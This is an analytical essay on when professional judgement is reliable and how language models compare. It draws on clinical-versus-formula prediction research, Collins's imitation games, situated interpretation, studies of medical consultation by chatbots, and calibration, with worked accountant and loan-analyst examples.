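Quick feedback does not help when there is little to learn from it, as with stockbrokers, who find out every day how the shares they recommended performed. Admissions officers have more to learn, but they rarely see how their decisions turned out. A formula based on past students' records can detect weak patterns that they miss.

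The auditor's row shows why an occupation is too broad a unit for judging reliability. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals, like auditors, are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and often don't know which. Differences between tasks may also explain why Shanteau's comparison puts insurance analysts among the occupations with good performance, while the underwriters in *Noise* disagreed by 55%. An analyst who handles thousands of similar claims gets plenty of feedback, but an underwriter who insures a bank against fraud may wait years to learn whether the price was right. Even then, a single claim, or the lack of one, is weak evidence.

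This reasoning risks being circular, because if experts do badly, one can say afterwards that their environment must have been irregular. Kahneman and Klein come close to this when they infer that long-term political events are unpredictable partly from the fact that experts predict them no better than newspaper readers do. One can check independently by seeing whether anything else predicts the outcome. If a formula succeeds where experts fail, as with university results, the regularity exists and the experts haven't learned it.

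### What formulas leave out

Defenders of professional judgement point out that a formula can only combine facts that somebody has chosen and measured. Bishop and Trout accept that discovering a good formula takes expertise. Nobody could have put some of the neonatal nurses' signs into an equation before the interviews, because only the nurses were using them. In the warehouse example, a formula for closing sites would have left out returns until someone spoke to the dispatch manager. Kahneman and Klein say a formula also needs, among other things, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that won't soon change. A company that closes one warehouse in a decade has none of these.

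This is a good defence of using experts to observe, but a poor defence of using them to weigh up their observations. Grove and Meehl count an interviewer's ratings among the facts that a formula can use. A psychologist could therefore rate how anxious a patient seemed, which may take great skill, and use the formula to determine how much that rating should count.

Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that no formula would include. An equation predicts from a professor's age, temperament and habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the equation, because its designer could not have listed every rare event that might keep a person at home.

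Experts who are allowed to overrule a formula also do so when nobody has broken a leg. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 5 wrong because of some rare and decisive fact, such as a broken leg. An expert spots all 5, but she also overrules the formula in 40 other cases, and is right in 15 of them and wrong in 25. She has corrected 20 errors and introduced 25, so the formula would have done better alone. These figures are invented, but something like this would explain Meehl's results. The professionals in those studies often knew things that the formula did not, so they could have taken any broken legs into account, but they still did worse than the formula.

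However, averages may undervalue what the expert does. If the 5 cases were patients who would have died and the 25 new errors led to some unnecessary tests, a hospital should be glad to have her. Klein regards the ability to recognise that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, and physicians' descriptions of difficult diagnoses support him. A study that counts every error equally cannot show how much this ability is worth.

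Much professional work is not prediction. A barrister constructs an argument, and a consultant works out which question the client should have asked. Meehl's comparisons therefore don't show that a formula could replace either of them, nor could they have shown that either has good judgement. Such work has no clear measure of success, which makes a formula impossible and also makes it hard for a person to learn from experience. A consultant whose client closes a warehouse, for example, never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed open. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, long experience is therefore the weakest guarantee of good judgement in some of the work that looks safest from formulas.

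### Appeals to experience

Capraro's claim is therefore too broad. Tacit judgement makes a neonatal nurse or a chess master reliable, but there is little reason to think it does the same for a stockbroker. An institution can also replace judgement with a procedure without misunderstanding expertise. In Kahneman and Klein's example of personal loans, algorithms have largely replaced loan officers and made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. The same may not be true of language models. Such algorithms did better largely because they always give the same answer to the same case, whereas Mercor found that a language model may do a task well in one run and badly in the next.

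Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right. Kahneman himself had felt sure about his officer candidates. People tend to feel confident when the information in front of them forms a consistent story, even if the information is flimsy. They then present the judgement too assertively, and others believe it more than they should. An underwriter who defends a price by citing 20 years in the business is asking the client to rely on experience in the way a reader might rely on a memo's good writing. Both often accompany good work, but neither shows the client whether this particular work is good. The appeal to experience may be harder to challenge, because a memo at least gives reasons that a reader can dispute.

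Judgement can be tested even when nobody can explain it. The nurses could not at first give their reasons, but a blood test could show whether the baby was infected. Where results are harder to get, the expert's history of practice can help, provided it is practice at the task in question. In the 2018 interview, Kahneman said he would usually have to choose a doctor by reputation, but for a surgeon he would ask how many times they had performed the particular operation.

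## Talking like an expert and doing expert work

Kahneman would ask surgeons what they had done, since a surgeon who has rarely performed an operation may still talk about it very well. Collins and his fellow sociologist Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialist field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about the field without being able to practise it. Much of the argument about language models is over whether they have anything more than interactional expertise.

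Collins and Evans distinguish talking like an expert from bluffing. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that peer reviewers have rarely done the kind of work they are reviewing, and that managers of large scientific projects choose between technologies without making day-to-day technical contributions. He also sat in on meetings at the US National Science Foundation where committees settled technical questions by talking, without doing calculations or experiments. At most, members reported the results of other people's calculations.

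*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of an argument of this kind that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO. Collins doubted that the physicists understood noise well enough to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already got the noise down to the required level, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. An outsider would probably have had no answer, but Collins, who could not have built a detector himself, knew enough to ask whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector. It hadn't, and the large detectors would need it. Barish agreed that this could bring new sources of noise, though he thought they were a matter of hard work rather than fundamental physics.

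### Passing as a physicist

Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on a game in which a hidden man pretends to be a woman while a judge questions him and a real woman. Collins adapted this imitation game to test whether he could pass as a gravitational wave physicist, and the result became public in 2006. A physicist in the field emailed seven technical questions, through a go-between, to Collins and to another gravitational wave physicist. Rivelles (2006), in *Another hoax in physics?*, quotes three of them. One was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to radiation from all over the sky. Another was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave if a detector's end mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges.

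Nine more gravitational wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The two wrong choices are weak evidence, because two people guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The seven undecided judges are better evidence, because they were looking for a sociologist and found nothing in the answers that identified him.

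The rules helped Collins. They banned mathematical questions, nobody asked about personal matters such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. Collins and Evans acknowledge all this. Specialists could not distinguish Collins's answers from a physicist's when the questions left out the mathematics, but that did not show he could do physics. By his own account, he couldn't calculate, contribute to papers or help to build the apparatus. Learning to answer as he did had taken him nearly a decade among the physicists.

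*Spot the physicist*, a review in Physics World, objects that the test's ban on mathematics removed much of what physicists do, and reports that an experimental gravitational wave physicist agreed. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test would.

### Readers who can't tell the difference

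A later game produced some evidence on that last point. By 2015 Collins was spending much less time with the physicists and wanted to know how far his expertise had faded. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a Cardiff physicist set eight new questions, which several groups answered and marked. Each answer earned one to four points, so the maximum score was 32.

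| Who answered | Average total from four gravitational wave physicists | Average total from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's research | 17 | 19 |

When specialists marked the answers, the astronomers scored barely higher than the social scientists and well below Collins. That counts against the reviewer, although answering questions differs from refereeing a paper.

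The marks from the two social scientists, who did not know the field, are more relevant to institutions. They gave everyone roughly the same score. The specialists had found the information in the answers that separated experts from the rest, but a reader already needed much of the expertise to see it. A physicist from another university did no better, giving the four groups 19, 18, 19 and 17. There were very few markers, but a hospital manager reading a radiologist's report is in much the same position as these three.

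The game also exposed a mistake by Collins. He was sure, contrary to the physicists, that a future detector should be underground mainly to escape the changing gravitational pull of moving air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found the effect to be small and were more concerned about tiny ripples in the ground. Collins and Evans call interactional expertise parasitic because it decays without regular contact with people who do the work.

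### The case that models only talk

In 2016 Collins described fluent speech by computers as a distant dream. Computers now have it, and critics complain that they have nothing more. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the most systematic case for this view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a model follows likely sequences of words and that nothing marks any sequence as true. They divide human judgement into seven stages and claim to find a basic difference between humans and models at each.

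| Difference | People, on this account | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a situation and what matters in it | Cut a string of characters into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations between words |
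| Motivation | Have emotions and goals that direct their judgement | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgement | Must always produce an answer |
| Value | Express values and have something at stake | Predict words, with nothing at stake |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that relying on such a system leads to epistemia, in which a plausible answer replaces evaluation and users feel they know something without having judged it. They insist that this does not depend on how often the answers are wrong, so even a perfectly accurate model would cause it.

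That makes the concept hard to use. A client who accepts a barrister's opinion has not done the judging either, having hired the barrister to do it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reply that the barrister has judged and the model has not, but that reply depends entirely on the seven differences. They also attribute epistemia to the models' architecture, whereas Quattrociocchi, writing alone in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. Institutions can influence how their staff interpret a model but have very little control over its architecture.

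The same article asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. Quattrociocchi expects readers to stop trusting this doctor. Collins and Evans are sceptical of machine intelligence, but their work gives a reason to doubt that reaction. They conjecture that somebody with enough exposure to a field's spoken language could match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Collins imagines a person, blind and in a wheelchair from birth, who comes to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player just by talking to players. In their experiments, blind people, who spend their lives talking with sighted people, passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. Collins and Evans have since qualified the conjecture, because some disabilities affect how the brain develops in infancy. If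 it is even roughly right, Quattrociocchi's doctor might be very good at diagnosis from written notes but very bad at feeling for a lump.

### Rating news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, looked for differences in process experimentally. They gave six models the home page text of 2,286 news sites, asked whether each site was reliable, and compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, an organisation that rates sites by fixed criteria. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, and two models each rejected about a third of them. The models were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right.

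Loru and colleagues then gave the models only the web address, and the results hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, Google's Gemini scored 0.86 with the page and 0.78 with the address alone, while OpenAI's GPT scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models must have relied largely on what they had learned about the sites in training. Loru and colleagues think this suggests that the models used association instead of judgement.

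But experts also rely on reputation, as the physicists did with Clapham's paper. Judging a site by its name fails when a respectable site changes hands or a new one appears, so comparisons between models and people should use those cases.

The models and 50 human participants also had to justify their ratings. According to Scientific American, the people referred to facts and past events, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. These justifications are weak evidence of how either group reached its ratings, since people, like the neonatal nurses, may not know how they judge. The six models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were also modest even by 2025 standards.

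### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested whether models can answer a question that nobody has written about. They started with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The first choice has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the other closed box has a two-in-three chance, and the contestant should switch.

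In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. About a year later, ChatGPT got it right. Collins and Thorne think its reasoning had not improved. They suggest that people had discussed Fraser's version online, or that somebody had added a correction by hand.

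In April 2025, researchers invented a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models they asked recommended switching boxes to get the car. All ten people whose answers they analysed considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and needs no petrol. For a contestant who wants a goat, sticking with the first box is better than switching, because that box has a two-in-three chance of containing one. One person made the still better choice of the open box, where a goat was already visible.

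The contrast is less clear-cut than it looks, because Collins and Thorne left out four other human replies, including a bare yes and a bare no. They had also just explained the standard solution to the participants, who could easily guess that the apocalypse had been included for a reason.

A bigger problem is that their theory can explain a model's success as easily as its failure. They predicted that models would solve the new puzzle within a year or two, once people had written about it, and decided in advance that this would not indicate better reasoning. They also concluded from the theory that models are at PhD level only in searching the literature, and that they fail when nobody has written about a question. The fair test of that claim is a problem whose answer nobody has published.

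### Unpublished and unsolved problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems, collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists in neighbouring specialities much longer. Many are variations on published work. One involves adapting a calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. The solver has to find the relevant paper, change its equations and solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's own authors about a day.

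OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run programs, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of under $3. It seemed at first to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists rechecked and found subtle errors in their own solutions. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that generates a given curve. No model found the solution, which required interpreting the question's terms somewhat loosely. Without web search, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46.

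This is almost the reverse of the imitation game. Astra can do the mathematics, which the game's rules excluded because Collins could discuss the physics but not calculate.

Collins and Thorne could reply that these problems need little originality, as Chandra and colleagues agree, and that the models answered 46 correctly without web search because they have memorised so much of the literature. That reply does not work for open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues mention several that AI agents solved in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that solutions to the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. A literature search could not have found the proof, because nobody had written it. In some cases the people prompting the agents had no formal expertise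 in mathematics, so they can hardly have supplied the ideas.

Collins and Thorne allow an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics may be one, but an agent that solves such puzzles is doing much more than searching the literature. They also say that any field in which computers contribute new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. If a machine's success is enough to put a field in that category, no success could count against their theory.

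Agents have improved at ordinary paid work too. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Some claims about the limits of models are therefore out of date. Models now reach PhD level in more than literature search, and they don't always fail when a question is new. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack any genuine reasoning, which is now wrong as a claim about what models can work out. They may be right that models don't reason the way people do, but that predicts nothing about the models' results. An agent can also test and correct its work by running a program, seeing that the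 output makes no sense and fixing its equations, or by submitting a proof to software that checks every step. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that a model has nowhere to test or withdraw a claim describes a chatbot answering from memory.

The claim that models lack an intuitive grasp of other minds was already doubtful in 2025. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises earlier research in which GPT-4 did at least as well as people on written tests of irony and false belief, and worse only on recognising a faux pas. Six models also averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. These tests don't require reading a face or a tone of voice. The results also don't address the claims about motivation and value, which concern a model's nature rather than its abilities.

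### From a different process to an unreliable one

Even if all seven differences are real, it doesn't follow that models judge badly. Meehl's formulas have no perception, memory, goals or understanding of what causes psychosis, and they produce an answer every time, whether or not they should. They fail at every stage by the standards of Quattrociocchi and colleagues, yet such formulas usually predicted at least as well as the professionals.

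The argument needs another premise, such as that models handle familiar cases using shortcuts that give wrong answers in unusual ones. Meehl's broken-leg case is an example of this with formulas. For a model, the evidence would be a sharp drop in accuracy when someone alters a familiar problem without making it harder. Fraser's glass-doors example provided such evidence in 2023.

Similar evidence exists for 2026 models, but mainly for the weaker ones. In the black hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used the published formulas for five dimensions without adapting them to four. Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, once took its starting values from a related paper although the question specified different ones, but it used the right values without web search. Collins and Thorne call this kind of error overshadowing, where well-known material overrides the details of the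 question. One of their examples is GPT-4o giving a 50% chance of survival to a cat that was dead before the experiment began. Astra solved both physics problems, so there is little evidence that the strongest models fail on altered cases, at least in physics.

It is too early to say that they don't. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each version of the test and checked only its final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, includes derivations under modified theoretical conditions and found remaining failures in theoretical structure and algebra, as well as missing arguments. An agent can reach the right number by an invalid argument that might fail in the next case.

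The differences in process also affect what an institution can infer from a good result. People know roughly which human abilities go together, so a physicist who solved 49 of these problems would seem a safe choice for many other technical jobs. Astra solved 98% of the physics problems, but in Anthropic's comparison it completed only about 21% of the freelance projects to a professional standard. That would be surprising in a person with the same physics score, although no single freelancer could do all the projects, which cover many trades. So a firm that has seen a model do one task brilliantly still has to test it on the next.

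Tests like TheoPhysEval also leave out much of a physicist's work. The specialists had already asked a good question about a theory and turned it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues say from experience that agents asked to propose problems dwell on details people find uninteresting, and that agents are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the first proves too hard. They can't quantify either observation.

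*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) measured a related ability, recognising good research, by having experts and a model compare ten pairs of AI-generated research reports. Five experts judged each pair. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. With only ten pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Choosing the better of two finished reports is also much easier than deciding what to investigate.

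## Interpreting the particular case

TheoPhysEval gave models questions that specialists had already chosen. Most professionals have to work out the questions themselves for every client. Schön (1983), in *The Reflective Practitioner*, called this problem setting. A professional faces a puzzling situation and decides which parts of it matter, what is wrong and what would be an improvement. Schön distinguished this from problem solving, in which the aims are fixed and someone chooses the best means.

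Engineers have good techniques for building a road once somebody has chosen which road to build. That choice combines questions of geography, money and politics, and if the finished road destroys a neighbourhood, the engineers face a new, ill-defined problem that their techniques don't cover. Schön compared professional practice to a landscape with high, hard ground, where research-based methods work, and a swamp, where they don't. He thought the problems that matter most to people were in the swamp. But he argued from examples, which are weak evidence that experienced professionals define problems well.

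### The map and the terrain

Situated interpretation means working out what a particular case is and what it calls for, from details that no general description contains. The idea owes a lot to *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), an anthropologist's study of people using a photocopier. Customers had complained to Xerox that a large new copier was too complicated. Suchman filmed colleagues at the company's research centre trying to use it, and even scientists and engineers struggled because they didn't know this particular machine.

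Other researchers at the centre built a computerised help system for the copier. It worked from a plan of what the user was trying to do and gave instructions for each step. But it could register only actions that changed the state of the machine, so it could not detect a user staring in confusion at the wrong tray. Suchman compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it, and people likewise make sense of instructions by looking at what is in front of them. The help system had the plan but little information about what was in front of the user.

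Plans also give a misleading picture of finished work. When people explain what they did, they tend to describe steps towards a goal and leave out the improvising, and professionals write many of their reports this way. The warehouse consultant's memo, for instance, would present the closure as following from costs and capacity, and probably wouldn't mention her day with the dispatch manager.

Suchman claimed that all purposeful action, however carefully planned, depends on circumstances in this way. Even if that is true, the circumstances don't always change the result. Loan algorithms ignore most of an applicant's circumstances and still do better than loan officers. Situated interpretation matters most when a detail that nobody thought to list would change the answer.

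### One note for two firms

Suppose that two small firms, Ashby and Bell, make fitted kitchens for housebuilders, and a bank asks each for an accountant's note on whether it can stay in business for the next twelve months. Their books are identical. Each firm has £200,000 in the bank, receives £150,000 a month, spends £140,000 a month and must repay a £180,000 loan at the end of the ninth month. By then it will have added £90,000 to its cash, so it can repay the loan and have £110,000 left. An accountant could reasonably conclude from either firm's books that "the company can meet its obligations for the next twelve months".

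Each firm also gets £90,000 of its monthly receipts from a single housebuilder, under a contract with no minimum order. The accountant notices this and asks both owners about that customer. Ashby's owner says the builder has just sent the drawings for its next site. Bell's owner mentions, in the middle of a story about something else, that the builder is fitting out its own workshop and will make its own kitchens from the spring.

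For Bell, this means the orders will stop after three months. Receipts will then fall to £60,000 a month. Bell will save £50,000 a month on materials and labour, but its costs will still be £90,000, so it will lose £30,000 a month. Its cash will rise to £230,000 by the end of the third month and fall to £50,000 by the end of the ninth, when it owes the bank £180,000.

| Step | Ashby | Bell |
|---|---|---|
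| Read the accounts and contracts | Healthy | Healthy |
| Notice what the forecast depends on | One customer provides 60% of receipts | One customer provides 60% of receipts |
| Ask the owner about that customer | More work is coming | Orders will stop after three months |
| Redo the forecast | £110,000 left after repaying the loan | £130,000 short when the loan is due |
| Write the note | Can meet its obligations | Cannot repay the loan without new money or new terms |

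The accountant learns the fact at the third step, and only because they noticed at the second that the customer was worth asking about. Someone who skipped the conversation could not make up for it by writing more carefully. They could prudently add that "the forecast depends on continued orders from the principal customer", but this is equally true of both firms, so it wouldn't help the bank tell them apart, and it would make the wrong note look more thorough.

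The bank's loan officer may not notice how general the note is, because people readily fit vague words to a particular case. Suchman describes an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students ask a student counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random. The students still found a consistent line of advice in the answers, and when two answers clashed, they assumed the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper purpose. A loan officer has figures to check and money to lose, so she should do better than the students. But she too will have Bell in mind when she reads the sentence about the principal customer, so it will seem to be about Bell.

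### Missing facts and open readings

The builder's plan was a missing fact, and it took only one question to learn it. Other uncertainties would remain even if the accountant knew every fact. Bell could dismiss half its staff, persuade the bank to extend the loan and carry on as a much smaller firm. Whether it would then have "stayed in business" depends on what one thinks the business is. The owner, the staff and the bank could disagree about this even if they all had the facts right.

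*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more information or better methods could in principle remove, from hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises when the same situation allows several legitimate interpretations. A physician can put a figure on epistemic uncertainty, such as a 70% likelihood of a bacterial infection, but Delacroix and colleagues think a percentage is the wrong way to express hermeneutic uncertainty.

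The main example is a patient who returns repeatedly with vague, changing complaints that might point to abuse at home. The physician has to decide whether to ask directly, although disclosure may carry risks for the patient, and what to write in the record. The example contains both kinds of uncertainty. Whether someone is hurting the patient is a matter of fact, and a physician could sensibly judge how likely it is. Whether to ask today, and how, also depends on what the physician owes the patient and what the patient would want. It is therefore better to classify each question within a case than the case as a whole.

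Delacroix and colleagues are less convincing about what AI can't do. They say that AI systems rely mostly on statistics about groups and typically can't assess a patient's individual circumstances, but a language model that has a patient's notes can discuss that patient's family and history. They would like systems to suggest, for example, that a pattern of visits deserves attention to family dynamics and more time for the patient's own account, which a current model could easily write. They also propose that professional communities jointly work out how AI should express such doubts. That proposal doesn't depend on models being poor at expressing them, but they report no trial of it.

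### Does expertise live in a head?

Bell's owner told the accountant about the workshop because the two of them were talking. Pakarinen and Huising (2025), in *Relational Expertise*, build a general argument on exchanges of this sort, drawing on field studies of professions. Forecasts that AI will take over professional work, they say, treat expertise as something a person has in their head, which a machine could reproduce without the surrounding people and places. They think the field studies support a different view, which Huising (2023), in slides also titled *Relational Expertise*, sets out roughly as follows:

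1. Professionals generate expertise through daily dealings with colleagues, clients, tools and institutions.
2. They apply it in interaction, adjusting it to the person they are advising.
3. It takes effect only if others recognise it, for example through a licence.
4. Training data and written guidance leave out what lies in these relations.
5. So AI cannot capture or replace professional expertise, and its output still needs professionals to adapt it and answer for it.

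*What AI Can't Know?*, the Journal of Management Studies article that summarises the argument, gives the examples of lawyers, who need to know how the courts work as well as the law, and weather scientists, who tailor their forecasts to their clients' needs.

The third premise is the problem because it makes being an expert depend partly on being taken for one. Miranda Vilchis (2025), in *Expertise Explained*, lists frauds among the difficulties for any purely social view of expertise. If recognition is enough, a convincing fraud is an expert until someone exposes him. On such a view, an institution also could not mistake fluent text for expertise, because accepting the text as expert work would make it expert work. Collins and Evans reject relational theories for a similar reason. According to American Scientist's review of their book, they think these theories reduce expertise to what people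 attribute to one another. The reviewer replies that Collins and Evans therefore ignore much of what is social about expertise.

In *Expertise in and Around Organizations*, Huising, Elmholdt and Mäkinen (2026) have since given a better answer than the reviewer's, separating the capacity to have an effect from recognition of that capacity. Virologists can make vaccines that work even if some people refuse to believe it, while astrologers have believers but no power to predict. On this account, people learn, test and use real abilities within communities, so expertise can be both relational and real. The answer works, but it saves the theory by no longer counting recognition as part of the ability.

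The remaining premises describe where professionals get their knowledge and how they use it, but they don't establish that the knowledge has to stay with them. In *Where does expertise live?*, Furze retells an example from the psychologist Robert Hoffman and his colleagues, in which a plumber talking with a customer in the customer's kitchen has to leave for an emergency. He takes with him both his knowledge of plumbing and what the customer has just told him about the sink. He could write down what the customer told him, just as Bell's accountant could add one line about the housebuilder to the file. Any reader, human or machine, could then use it. A feel for how the local building trade works, which is closer to collective tacit knowledge, would be much harder to write down.

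Huising's slides also contain the claim that AI does not adjust its recommendations to the people it advises. That was already doubtful in 2023, since anyone could ask a chatbot to explain something more simply. Medicine is a harder test, because the patient may not know which details the adviser needs.

### Patients who leave out the important part

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public by Bean and colleagues (2026). When the researchers gave written medical scenarios directly to language models, the models named the right condition 94.9% of the time. When people worked through the scenarios with a model's help, their success rate was below 34.5%.

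In a written scenario, as in the accountant's file after the conversation with the owner, somebody has already chosen the facts that matter. A person who feels ill hasn't done that. Physicians do much of this selection by asking questions. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. But the drop from 94.9% may have happened because participants left out symptoms, the models failed to ask, or participants ignored a good answer. The two percentages don't distinguish between these causes.

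Hua and colleagues examined the models' questions using four cases that begin with a vague message and reveal the danger later. In July 2026 they ran the cases on three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply already included advice on managing at home. One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". All three models responded with home care and warning signs, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medication. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Every model recognised the danger once the script revealed this.

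The models did much better when the first message was "chest hurt". All three replies began with emergency warning signs and included questions, which suggests that the replies depended on how alarming the patient's own words were.

Hua and colleagues then told the models to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. The number of conversations in which the models gave advice before asking questions fell from 9 to none. Getting them to ask the decisive question was harder. In a further test, another model played the patient and answered only what it was asked. Before the script forced the patient to mention the insulin, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. But in a case of a swollen calf, the long car journey that suggested a blood clot came up in all six runs.

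*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes such failures to training. Developers train models to continue the text they are given and to please users, so the models have the knowledge needed to ask questions but not the objective of asking them. This explanation fits the improvement after the models were instructed to ask. It doesn't fully explain the missed diabetes, because the instruction gave them that objective and their questions were still the wrong ones.

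Asking a question too late can be nearly as bad as not asking it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. The model should ask a clarifying question next, but it puts the question at the end of a long reply, where a dizzy person may never reach it. The answer matters because a user who also reported weakness on one side would need an ambulance, while one who had skipped lunch and soon felt better might need only a little advice.

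Hua and colleagues did not repeat the study with members of the public, so their results neither confirm nor replace the figure of 34.5%. They ran each fixed case once per model and setting. They had no physicians for comparison, and a busy physician might also forget to ask about diabetes. The three models they tested were not the strongest of 2026. But their results do show that newer models could still fail to ask for information that a written scenario provides.

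Hua and colleagues also report a test in which ChatGPT Health directed more than half of emergencies to an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if friends or family played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers set such tests accounts for some of the failures they find. This is a good reason for caution about the exact rates, and it also supports the broader point that a model's score depends heavily on how the case is presented.

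### Agents that can ask

An AI agent can learn much more about a situation than the copier's help system could. It can search a firm's files, email the owner and, if the firm allows it, listen to meetings. In the second edition of her book, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman maintained that her original argument still held, because people and machines have very unequal access to what is going on around them. The size of that gap now depends partly on what an institution lets the agent see.

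A good agent could handle Bell's case. It would notice, perhaps more reliably than a tired accountant, that one customer provides 60% of the receipts, and ask the owner about it. If he answered frankly, the note would be right. The agent might also find the builder's plans in an email that the owner had forgotten. It could repeat the check every month, whereas few small firms could afford to pay an accountant to do so. Agents can therefore remove most of the problem where a fact is on record or someone will supply it when asked.

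Models still have to work out what to ask when nothing in the file suggests it. Bell's accounts pointed to the main customer, but the furniture company's accounts showed no sign of the returns. This will probably become less of a problem, since a standard list of questions would have uncovered the vomiting patient's diabetes, and stronger models may not need such a list.

Whether people will answer is less predictable. Bell's owner mentioned the workshop in passing to someone he had no reason to fear. He might be more guarded with an agent if he knew its notes went straight to the bank, although some owners might find it easier to admit trouble to a machine. A firm could test this by having accountants and agents interview the same clients and comparing what they learn.

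More access would not settle whether a Bell half its present size would count as having stayed in business. An agent could set out the possible readings and what each would mean for the staff, the owner and the bank, perhaps better than the accountant would. The people concerned would still have to choose a reading, and they can do so only if the agent tells them there is a choice.

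## Knowing when not to answer

If Bell's owner had refused to talk about his main customer, the accountant could still have written a fluent note, but it might have been better to tell the bank that they did not know enough to give an opinion. Capraro lists the handling of uncertainty among the things that make expert judgement reliable. It involves calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right, and suspending judgement, or declining to answer because one does not know enough.

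### Calibration and caution

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she puts the chance of rain at 70%, on about 20% of the days when she puts it at 20%, and so on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. One wet day after a 20% forecast does not show that she is poorly calibrated, because she expected rain on one in five such days.

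Being calibrated is different from sounding cautious or from knowing a lot. Suppose three analysts each estimate how likely 100 small firms are to repay a loan, and 75 of the firms do.

| Analyst | Estimated chance of repayment | Firms that repaid | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% for 50 firms, 60% for the other 50 | 45 of the first group, 30 of the second | Yes |
| Ben | 75% for every firm | 75 of 100 | Yes |
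| Carla | 60% for every firm | 75 of 100 | No |

Carla sounds the most cautious, but she is badly calibrated because her results justify more confidence than she expresses. A bank that relied on her might turn away sound borrowers. Ben is calibrated but can't tell the bank which firms are risky. Anna can, but the bank would discover this only by recording her estimates and what happened afterwards.

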